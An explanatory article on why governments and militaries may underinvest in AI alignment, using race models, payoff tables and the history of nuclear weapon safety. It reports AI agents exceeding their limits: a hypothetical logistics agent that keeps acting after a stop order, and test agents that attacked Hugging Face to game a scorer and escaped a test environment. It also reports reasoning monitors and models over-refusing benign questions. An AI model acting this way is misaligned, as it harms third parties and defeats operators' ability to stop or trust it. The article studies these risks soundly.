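# Incentives for governments and militaries to skimp on AI alignment

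## What it means for a state to skimp on alignment

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developer or operator intends, even when nobody is watching it. This work is necessary because developers do not write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They train the system by rewarding good results, and it can learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. In one well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game kept circling back to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Alignment takes time and money and sometimes lowers performance, so a developer may decide to leave some of it undone. Much of the writing on this temptation is about private companies, but states face it too. They build, buy and regulate AI systems, and their military rivals push them to move fast. They also have a strong, long-standing interest in armed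 forces that obey.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review on AI in defense, gives the example of a logistics system with authority to redirect an army's shipments. An operator discovers that the data are unreliable and suspends that authority. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service, past the point at which anyone can safely cancel them. Loss of control means that the responsible people can no longer stop or correct an AI system in time. The operator has therefore lost control even if the stop order takes effect after the convoy has left.

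The agent may not have intended to defy anyone. It may have learned in training to put finishing the job above staying within its orders, which is a failure of alignment. Or an engineer may have set up the permissions so badly that the stop order never reached it, which better alignment would not fix. Loss of control also comes in degrees, and some incidents are far less serious than a system that nobody can bring back under control. In August 2026, according to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. Its staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing.

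The most serious public case so far dates from July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which AI agents, isolated from one another, had to exploit flaws in software, and some of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work on OpenAI's premises, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI first considered the break-in a security problem, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it now attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies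 to solve hard tasks".

### What alignment leaves out

Public debate conflates alignment with reliability, contract terms and the law. If the logistics system misjudges demand and sends fuel to the wrong depot, it is unreliable rather than misaligned, because it pursued the right goal. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes this distinction for software agents by asking separately whether an agent accomplished its task (competence), stayed within its authority (restraint) and rejected an adversary's attempts to steer it (resistance). The agents that broke into Hugging Face were highly competent by any ordinary standard but failed on restraint. A test that records only whether a model refuses or complies with a request does not measure restraint.

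Now suppose the company's contract forbids customers to use the system for choosing targets. That is a usage restriction, a developer's contractual limit on what a customer may do with its model. It doesn't govern how the system itself behaves, so an army could comply fully with the contract and still run a misaligned system.

Or suppose that a commander orders the system to cut off food to a besieged town, and it does so promptly and exactly. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime, but the system is perfectly aligned with its commander. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "bad principal problem". When the person in charge wants to misuse a system, better alignment helps the misuse succeed.

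People confuse alignment with developers' restrictions because the two can overlap. Guest and colleagues define alignment by what the developer intends, and a developer can train its restrictions into a model. When such a model refuses a commander's order, it is aligned with the company but disobedient to the army. Official terms do not resolve the confusion. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 refers to "imperfect alignment", while an American national security memorandum of June 2026 uses the terms controllability (the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action) and steerability (the ability to shape its internal behavior towards given objectives).

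Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this vocabulary. In engineering, safety means keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines thresholds of acceptable risk. They argue that AI companies have replaced this meaning with looser ones, including alignment, and that talk of an arms race with China then helps to lower the thresholds. Their objection has merit, since a ministry could call its model aligned and still field a system that no safety engineer would approve. But the older standards alone may not catch an agent that works around its restrictions to finish a task.

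### What alignment costs

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra time, money or lost performance that an aligned system involves compared with an unaligned one. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with popularizing it. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote when ChatGPT was new and he led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay. For a defense ministry, it would take five separate forms.

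Alignment requires research to find methods that work and apply them. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. The estimate is old and concerns a system that answered questions, so it is weak evidence of what it would cost to align agents that act for days on end.

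**Slower release.** OpenAI spent about nine months aligning GPT-3, which involved collecting examples, training on human preferences and evaluating the result. The same steps later took about three months because staff could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last, since more capable models will at some point need new techniques. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) treats a system's arrival date as a form of competitiveness separate from its performance and cost. Armed forces that expect a war will care a good deal about that date.

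**Testing.** Militaries formally check a system before and after they field it, a process they call test and evaluation. For an AI agent, these checks have to include tasks it could finish only by exceeding its permissions. Eurasia Review proposes that a system that finishes a task this way should fail the test, whatever it delivered. The checks would start again with each new model, added tool or wider permission, so testing is a recurring expense.

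**Refused and degraded tasks.** Safety training makes models refuse some requests they should accept. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that models with such training refused 23.9% of sensitive questions about culture across 16 countries, against 12.4% of benign ones. The training recipe predicted the gap, but model size did not. A military doctor who asks about nerve agents may well be refused too. Training can also make the answers worse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures this as the usefulness lost on harmless requests, compared with a version of the model without the safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures it as the drop in reasoning scores from the original model. Leike converts the loss into computing power: if the aligned model has to try every task twice to match the unaligned one, the alignment tax is 100%.

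OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on much of its internal work but not on the July tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It also paused some training and held back its largest planned run, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". These are OpenAI's own judgments in hindsight, and it gave no figure for the cost, but they show that the running costs of alignment can be heavy even for a rich developer.

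Researchers disagree about how much a developer must give up overall to align an AI system. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that alignment might be a net gain. Leike offers some evidence for this, noting that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, finds that the results so far do not justify assuming that alignment must make models less useful. But the InstructGPT comparison measures how helpful a model is when asked, which is the part of alignment that customers would pay for anyway. It is harder to sell them a model that also shows restraint under pressure when nobody is watching it.

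Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into a formula:

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s stands for the odds that a developer causes no disaster, X for the computing power it uses for safety, and p for the performance of its system. A and α describe how effectively that computing power produces safety, and θ sets the size of the tax. If θ is zero or below, better performance does not increase the computing power needed for safety. Suppose θ = 1, α = 0.5, and a developer starts with a 90% chance of no disaster, or odds of nine to one. If it doubles performance without using more computing power for safety, the odds halve and the chance falls to about 82%. To get back to 90%, it must use four times as much computing power for safety. The shape of the formula is an assumption, and Jensen and colleagues concede that there is far less research on how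 safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

### Why carelessness matters most when alignment is affordable

markovial and Dakara, in the Alignment Forum's entry on the alignment tax, start from the extremes. If aligning a system costs nothing, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If it costs everything the system can do, no budget helps, and the only safe course is not to build. Between these two, alignment is available at a price, and the danger comes from whoever declines to pay. A careless developer, in this sense, is one that could align its systems at a known cost and chooses not to.

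A few such developers can keep the overall risk high even when many others are careful. In the base case of Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer may cause a disaster independently, so the chance that none does is the product of their individual chances of avoiding one. If three developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster and a fourth has a 70% chance, the overall chance is about 68%. The three careful developers could not raise it above 70%, however much they spent.

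A developer can underspend on alignment without being reckless by its own standards. Part of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, and a developer that bears only part of the loss will tend to spend too little on preventing it. The developer must also pay for precautions before anyone knows whether they are necessary. Guest and colleagues add that partial alignment can make this worse, because it may make a system safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but still too unsafe for everyone else. They call this range a "dangerous valley".

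All this assumes that alignment is affordable, which nobody has yet shown for the most capable systems. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that its own alignment training was "not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own". A developer that tries hard and fails is not careless. But outsiders can distinguish failure from carelessness only if they know which precautions were available and what they cost, and that information is seldom public. The July break-in is a partial exception. OpenAI already had the monitors and missed or failed to act on warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's own technical account.

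### Developer, customer, rule-maker

A state is a developer when a ministry or an army trains its own model or retrains an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public). It can then skimp in every way a company can, by doing less research, running shorter tests or skipping monitoring. It is still tempted to do so even though it has no customers to lose to a competitor. Leike points out that even without competition, the expense discourages investment and each day of delay has a downside. A general staff that wants a capability this year is in much the same position as an impatient customer.

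More often the state buys its AI, and it can skimp by leaving safety requirements out of the contract. Eurasia Review recommends that contractors demonstrate, under stress, that withdrawing a permission takes effect in every delegated process and queued job, and that records the AI cannot alter confirm this. It also recommends that operators practice working without the system, because otherwise nobody will dare to switch it off. A program office in a hurry can waive each of these requirements. It can also ask for the developer's own safeguards to be removed. When OpenAI reran its July test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, at best, more than a hundredfold. A model's safety can therefore depend heavily on the setup around it, and a military customer that asks for a version without the usual safeguards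 takes over a large part of the responsibility for alignment, whether or not it budgets for it.

As rule-maker, the state decides what penalties others face for carelessness. It can require licenses for the riskiest deployments, as Guest and colleagues recommend, or let courts punish negligence. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes one allegation, not yet tested in court, that closely resembles the logistics example. The suit alleges that an agent escaped its test environment in September, after OpenAI had tightened security, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the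 run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

A government that makes the rules skimps by writing weak ones, not enforcing them, or exempting its own armed forces. Its reason may have little to do with domestic companies. Jensen and colleagues observe that countries may have an incentive to regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. That incentive would give a government a motive to be careless itself when it ought to be correcting careless developers.

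## Why rivalry rewards cutting safety, and when fear of losing control reverses it

A state without rivals could take as long as it liked over alignment, but when a rival is close behind, every month of testing increases the risk that the rival finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure in a short mathematical model, and a good deal of later work builds on it.

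### Why cutting corners pays

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner builds an AI.

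Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out cases where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the gain is εse/μ. The added risk hurts only if the team wins, which among n equal teams it does one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams go on cutting until gain and cost are equal, at

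s = μ/(en)

or they stay at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1.5, each chooses s = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If enmity falls to 0.8, the chance drops to about 6%. With five bitter rivals it is 70%. A small μ means that cutting corners counts for more than skill, and this too raises the risk. When μ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

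Disaster becomes more likely as the two bitter rivals learn more about their capabilities. If each knows its own capability but not the other's, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 50%, and if each knows both, it is about 52%. When both capabilities are known, the stronger team always wins, but only by limiting its safety to the size of its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival chooses s = 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because any more care would give the rival a reason to overtake it.

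There are exceptions. Open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins a race with many teams.

The finding about knowledge depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this rule for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is, measured by m. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states can see each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others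 find that they are level and cut safety drastically. On balance, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the model, the loser's precautions can also affect the outcome. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety turns into a public good that each side leaves to the other.

How far behind a state is also affects how much risk it takes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn over time how to use a technology safely and decide at each step whether to wait. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A hostile state that is slightly behind will risk using the technology without waiting, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Governments that try to keep a capable enemy just behind them may therefore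 be giving it the strongest incentive to neglect safety.

Governments can also influence the race through the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues model this with three numbers: α, the return on computing power spent on safety; θ, the size of the alignment tax; and β, how fast performance grows with computing power. For two identical developers, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer if, and only if, θ is greater than α/β. This is because a developer that multiplies all its computing power by c multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling all its computing power reduces those odds by about 29%. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling raises them by about 19%. In this model, a government that subsidizes chips for everyone therefore makes AI more dangerous if the alignment tax is heavy and safer if it is light.

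Subsidizing a single developer has a less consistent effect. A small subsidy can reduce safety, but a large enough one pushes the chance of disaster towards zero, because the favored developer no longer fears its competitor and can spend on precautions. Jensen and colleagues found these results by computer simulation, and applying them to a real chip subsidy requires a decent estimate of θ.

### Two states and the price of losing control

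In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is always worth 0, so a greater fear of disaster appears only as lower enmity. An example with two states and invented numbers shows the fear more directly.

In a simple model, two states race to build an AI, and each chooses to be careful or to rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. A careful winner loses control of its AI in 5% of cases, and a rushed winner in 20%. A state gets 100 if it wins and keeps control, and −50 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

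| State | Rival | Calculation | State's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) − 0.05C | 23.75 − 0.05C |
| Rushes | Careful | 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2C) + 0.2 × (−0.95 × 50 − 0.05C) | 54.5 − 0.17C |
| Careful | Rushes | 0.2 × (0.95 × 100 − 0.05C) + 0.8 × (−0.8 × 50 − 0.2C) | −13 − 0.17C |
| Rushes | Rushes | 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50) − 0.2C | 20 − 0.2C |

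The states always do better if both are careful than if both rush, but neither controls what the other does. Against a careful rival, rushing improves a state's prospects by 30.75 and raises the risk of losing control from 5% to 17%. The added risk is an expected loss of 0.12C, so the state does better by rushing as long as C is below about 256. Against a rival that rushes, rushing improves the state's prospects by 33 and raises the risk only from 17% to 20%, so the state does better by rushing until C reaches 1,100. Being careful reduces the risk very little when the rival rushes, since the rival will probably win and use the more dangerous system anyway.

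If C is below 256, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. Trust does not help, because even a state certain that its rival will be careful gets more by rushing (37.5 when C is 100) than by being careful too (18.75). The payoffs have to change, through penalties or a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one such bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep to the pact out of self-interest.

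When C is between 256 and 1,100, the states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to rush if the other rushes. Both outcomes are stable, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. At C = 300, a state needs to be at least 82% sure that its rival will be careful for being careful to be the better choice. That threshold falls to 50% at C = 425 and about 3% at C = 1,000. Talks between Washington and Beijing could do the most good in this range, by assuring each side that the other will be careful. Above 1,100, a state is careful even if it knows that its rival is rushing, so fear of losing control has completely reversed the incentive to rush.

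In an assurance game, it helps states to learn how careful a rival is, whereas Armstrong and colleagues warn about states learning how capable a rival is. In principle, a state could show its testing procedures without showing how good its models are.

On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, enmity in the example falls as C rises. It equals 150/(100 + C), which is 1 when C is 50, 0.42 when C is 256 and 0.125 when C is 1,100. So for care to be a state's best choice whatever its rival does, the state must see the rival's victory as much less bad than losing control.

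In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found a similar division into three ranges by simulating a population of developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Suppose careless developers advance 50% faster than careful ones in a short race for a large prize. If a careless winner's chance of disaster is above about 78%, the population settles on safety. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with safety, but the population drifts into carelessness. Below 33%, carelessness is better even for the group, because the benefits of the technology arrive sooner. The two-state example has no equivalent of this last range, because rushing there determines who gets the prize but not when it arrives.

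Han and colleagues also tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies the other side's last move. Such reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it made no difference in theirs. In their model a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the result does not carry over directly to a loss of control that hurts everyone. Still, it is a reason to doubt that reciprocity alone would lead two states to develop AI safely.

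### When leaders get the sums wrong

The thresholds of 256 and 1,100 shift considerably if the example's assumptions change one at a time.

| Assumption | Rushing always pays below | Care always pays above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 256 | 1,100 |
| A lone rusher wins 60% of the time instead of 80% | 58 | 100 |
| Winning and losing the race matter a fifth as much | 51 | 220 |
| Both risks of losing control are a fifth as large | 1,756 | 7,100 |
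| A rushed winner loses control in 10% of cases instead of 20% | 969 | 3,950 |

A leader who wrongly believes that the risks are a fifth of their true size will act on that belief. A state with C at 1,200 would then rush against any rival, even though the true odds call for care in every case. This mistake is quite likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction because nobody has any experience of it. They add that apparent success in aligning earlier systems could make governments complacent. Even leaders who take the danger seriously will disagree about what is safe, and the least worried of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

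Real improvements in safety can backfire for a related reason. Suppose that C is 400 and the two states trust each other enough to be careful, so the risk is 5%. Researchers then halve the risk of a rushed system, from 20% to 10%. Rushing is now each state's better choice whatever the other does, as long as C is below 969, so both states rush and the overall risk doubles to 10%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation and finds that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest versions of a technology safer, so long as competitors are not yet using them. A government that funds alignment research would be wise to consider whether the results will make its rivals, or its own generals, more willing to rush.

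C also includes only the losses that the decision-maker counts. If losing control would do 1,000 units of damage worldwide but a leader counts only the fifth that falls on their own country, C is 200 and rushing is the better choice for that leader. Short terms in office have a similar effect when the benefits of winning come quickly and the harm comes late. A president with two years left may claim credit for a breakthrough and leave a successor to deal with the system's failures. But if the benefits take as long to arrive as the harm, the president discounts both equally and this temptation disappears.

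Some leaders may fear defeat so much that very little would deter them. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, much as some Cold War Americans said "better dead than Red". Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both men treat the prize as enormous, but we can't tell from these remarks how either would weigh an actual risk of losing control.

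Leaders can also misjudge their rivals. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. In the assurance range, this kind of error is enough to cause a race between two states that would both rather be careful.

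Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful. They want weapons they can trust and effective control over their troops, and they often specify equipment that is tougher than the civilian version but performs less well. Scharre (2021) acknowledges these reasons in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* but thinks competition could override them. Militaries are used to accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, and accidents of all kinds caused almost a third of deaths in the US military.

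Scharre's most telling case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. No foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft of this kind, and the victims were American. Since the program skipped tests even when American lives were at risk, a military's wish for reliable equipment does little to guarantee that it will fund alignment, where much of the harm may fall on others.

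However, the Osprey's managers did not knowingly accept 30 deaths to get the aircraft. Nobody knows a new technology's accident rate until it is tested, and Scharre points out that institutions can distort their own view of the risk, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Slow procurement does not ensure that testing comes first. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

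### Is there a race at all?

Scharre rejects the phrase "AI arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year compared with a usual 4 or 5%. One estimate put American defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

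The spending figure is six years old, so it is weak evidence of whether Wallace's definition applies today. Scharre's worry about safety doesn't depend on whether it does. He describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. One danger is that each side automates more of its operations to keep pace with the other, until combat moves too fast for people to control. The other is that each side fields AI before testing it properly. A state can do that on a small budget, and believing that its rival is about to do the same is enough of a motive.

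Rendall and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the race to superintelligence. They argue that China does not clearly talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors have constructed nearly all of the story that China is racing. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed exports of powerful Nvidia chips to China under certain conditions. Public behavior is limited evidence of what a secretive government is doing. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, the two countries may be in an assurance game that American officials mistake for a prisoner's dilemma, and China may start to race because it believes the story too.

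Some people who accept that the race is real conclude that the more careful side should win it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. The simulations by Jensen and colleagues support him if the lead is overwhelming, but suggest that a modest lead can make things worse. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead became overwhelming, and that Washington might not use the lead for safety. Their first objection is uncertain, because they also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, though they think war becomes more likely if one side can see the other's AI improving explosively. They also cite the "Manhattan trap" argument that racing to superintelligence defeats its own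 purpose.

Even if the race is real, it is a separate question what a state gains by being careless. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He judges it by its own standard, national security. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that this kind of policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers substantially, and if speed brings more security than the lost safeguards did.

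He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so an advantage gained by cutting safety may disappear within a year. Clear rules can also speed up development by reducing uncertainty about liability. Once safeguards are gone, adversaries and criminals can use the same dangerous capabilities.

In the two-state example, a short-lived lead makes winning and losing matter less. If they matter a fifth as much, being careful is always the better choice once C is above 220. If carelessness also adds little speed, so that a state rushing alone wins only 60% of the time, the threshold is lower still. Abiri's case is stronger for the short-lived lead than for the small gain in speed. Much of his evidence on regulation comes from environmental rules, and lighter paperwork for a car maker is weak evidence of what it costs to test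 an AI agent thoroughly. A rival could also catch up on standard tests and still lose decisively, if AI began to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months was enough. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that possibility, which nobody can yet rule out.

Abiri argues that the policy persists because it benefits technology companies, which want freedom from oversight, and politicians, who want a simple story. If so, a government may rush even when caution is in the state's interest, and better information about the rival would not stop it. Rendall and colleagues suspect something similar, noting that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry.

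A state that wants to reassure its rival has to overcome the suspicion that its promises are empty. Scharre therefore recommends costly signals, such as visible spending on safety research and on facilities for testing military AI. He also suggests that governments be more open about how they test, while keeping the technical details secret. Finally, he suggests that officials stop announcing an arms race, because a rival that believes them has a reason to cut its own tests short.

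## How the nuclear powers paid for weapon safety

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of armed forces deciding how much readiness to give up for safety. Most of the declassified record is American, and much of it comes from engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. The record therefore mostly reflects the engineers' side of a long dispute with the military.

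Sandia uses "always/never" to mean that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, equates "always" with reliability and "never" with safety. These goals conflict because every safety switch is one more part that can fail in wartime.

Suppose a switch sticks open once in 1,000 launches and closes by mistake once in 100 crashes (the numbers are invented). With one switch, a weapon works in 99.9% of launches, and the switch fails to protect it in 1% of crashes. With two independent switches in series, the weapon works in 99.8% of launches, and both switches fail to protect it in only 0.01% of crashes. But a fire or a crash can defeat both switches at once. The second switch then adds much less safety than these figures would give, and it still makes the weapon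 less reliable.

Commanders also wanted weapons they could use quickly. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that early bombs were almost absolutely safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which already had the material inside and were ready to use immediately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", but a 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The study also gave the military a selfish reason to care about safety, since an accident could turn the public against the arsenal or be mistaken for the start of a war.

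### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew members died, and two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell to the ground.

One bomb went through most of its arming sequence on the way down. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out the pins that kept the bomb's generator from starting. The bomb's parachute opened, which activated a battery and several other devices. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented the detonation. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. But when that bomb hit the ground, the shock turned the same kind of switch to "armed", and only damage to the contacts kept the switch from working.

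Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later said the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes a 1969 memo in which the Sandia scientist Parker Jones judged that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, but the Air Force had not finished installing it. After the crash, the Air Force put this type of bomb into storage until the work was done. Stevens, who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, knew of no procedure for checking that such fixes reached the weapons on time. Concern for readiness doesn't fully explain the delay, because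 the modification removed cords attached to the pins, and the general in charge of the bombers had complained in 1959 that those cords were awkward in operation.

### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that guards against unauthorized use rather than accidents. While the switch is open, the weapon cannot arm. To close it, the operator connects a control box and enters a code, which early versions limited to four digits. The box then sends the switch a matching series of electrical pulses. The operator receives the code with the president's authorization, so a thief or rogue officer who lacks the code cannot use the weapon.

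The switch used to lock American nuclear weapons began as a safety device. Many weapons can sense that they are in flight before they arm, but a demolition charge never flies, so the Sandia engineer Don Wilkes designed a switch that required an artificial signal before the charge could arm. In 1960 two of his colleagues described it to Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist at Los Alamos. That December, Agnew went on an inspection trip with members of Congress who were worried about the custody of American weapons in Europe, and he realized that the switch could address their concern. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" individual might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

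The armed services were much less keen. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) quotes the Joint Chiefs' objection: "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." Three committees under military or Pentagon officials studied the idea, and some concluded that ordinary security was enough. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, which sounded less like a restriction.

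Kennedy overruled them by signing the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) that June, which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The United States National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the program had the highest national priority by March 1963. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, received an extra $23 million, so the services did not have to provide that money themselves.

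Locks on nuclear weapons also caused practical problems. A demonstration set with control boxes and batteries weighed about 25 pounds, and the batteries and chargers were unreliable in the field. Stevens remembers "extreme resentment" among military personnel, who felt that civilians had forced equipment on them that endangered their missions. But the locks helped make it acceptable to keep stationing weapons with allies, which resembles the risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

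### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order did not cover missiles based in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, its new land-based missile, until it received a feasibility report, according to the United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with the code 00000000. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon told Congress no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded with Air Force documents. In the 1973 manual, the dials on the panel are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which controlled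 the missiles, describes a 1977 change that removed the enabling code from the launch centers, so that crews would receive it only with an order to launch.

The history shows that the crew already had the code before the change, so the panel could not stop them from launching without permission. This matters more than whether the code was all zeros, which the manual and Blair's experience make very likely but the Air Force still denies. Even if Blair is right, the Air Force did not break Kennedy's order, which covered only weapons in NATO commands.

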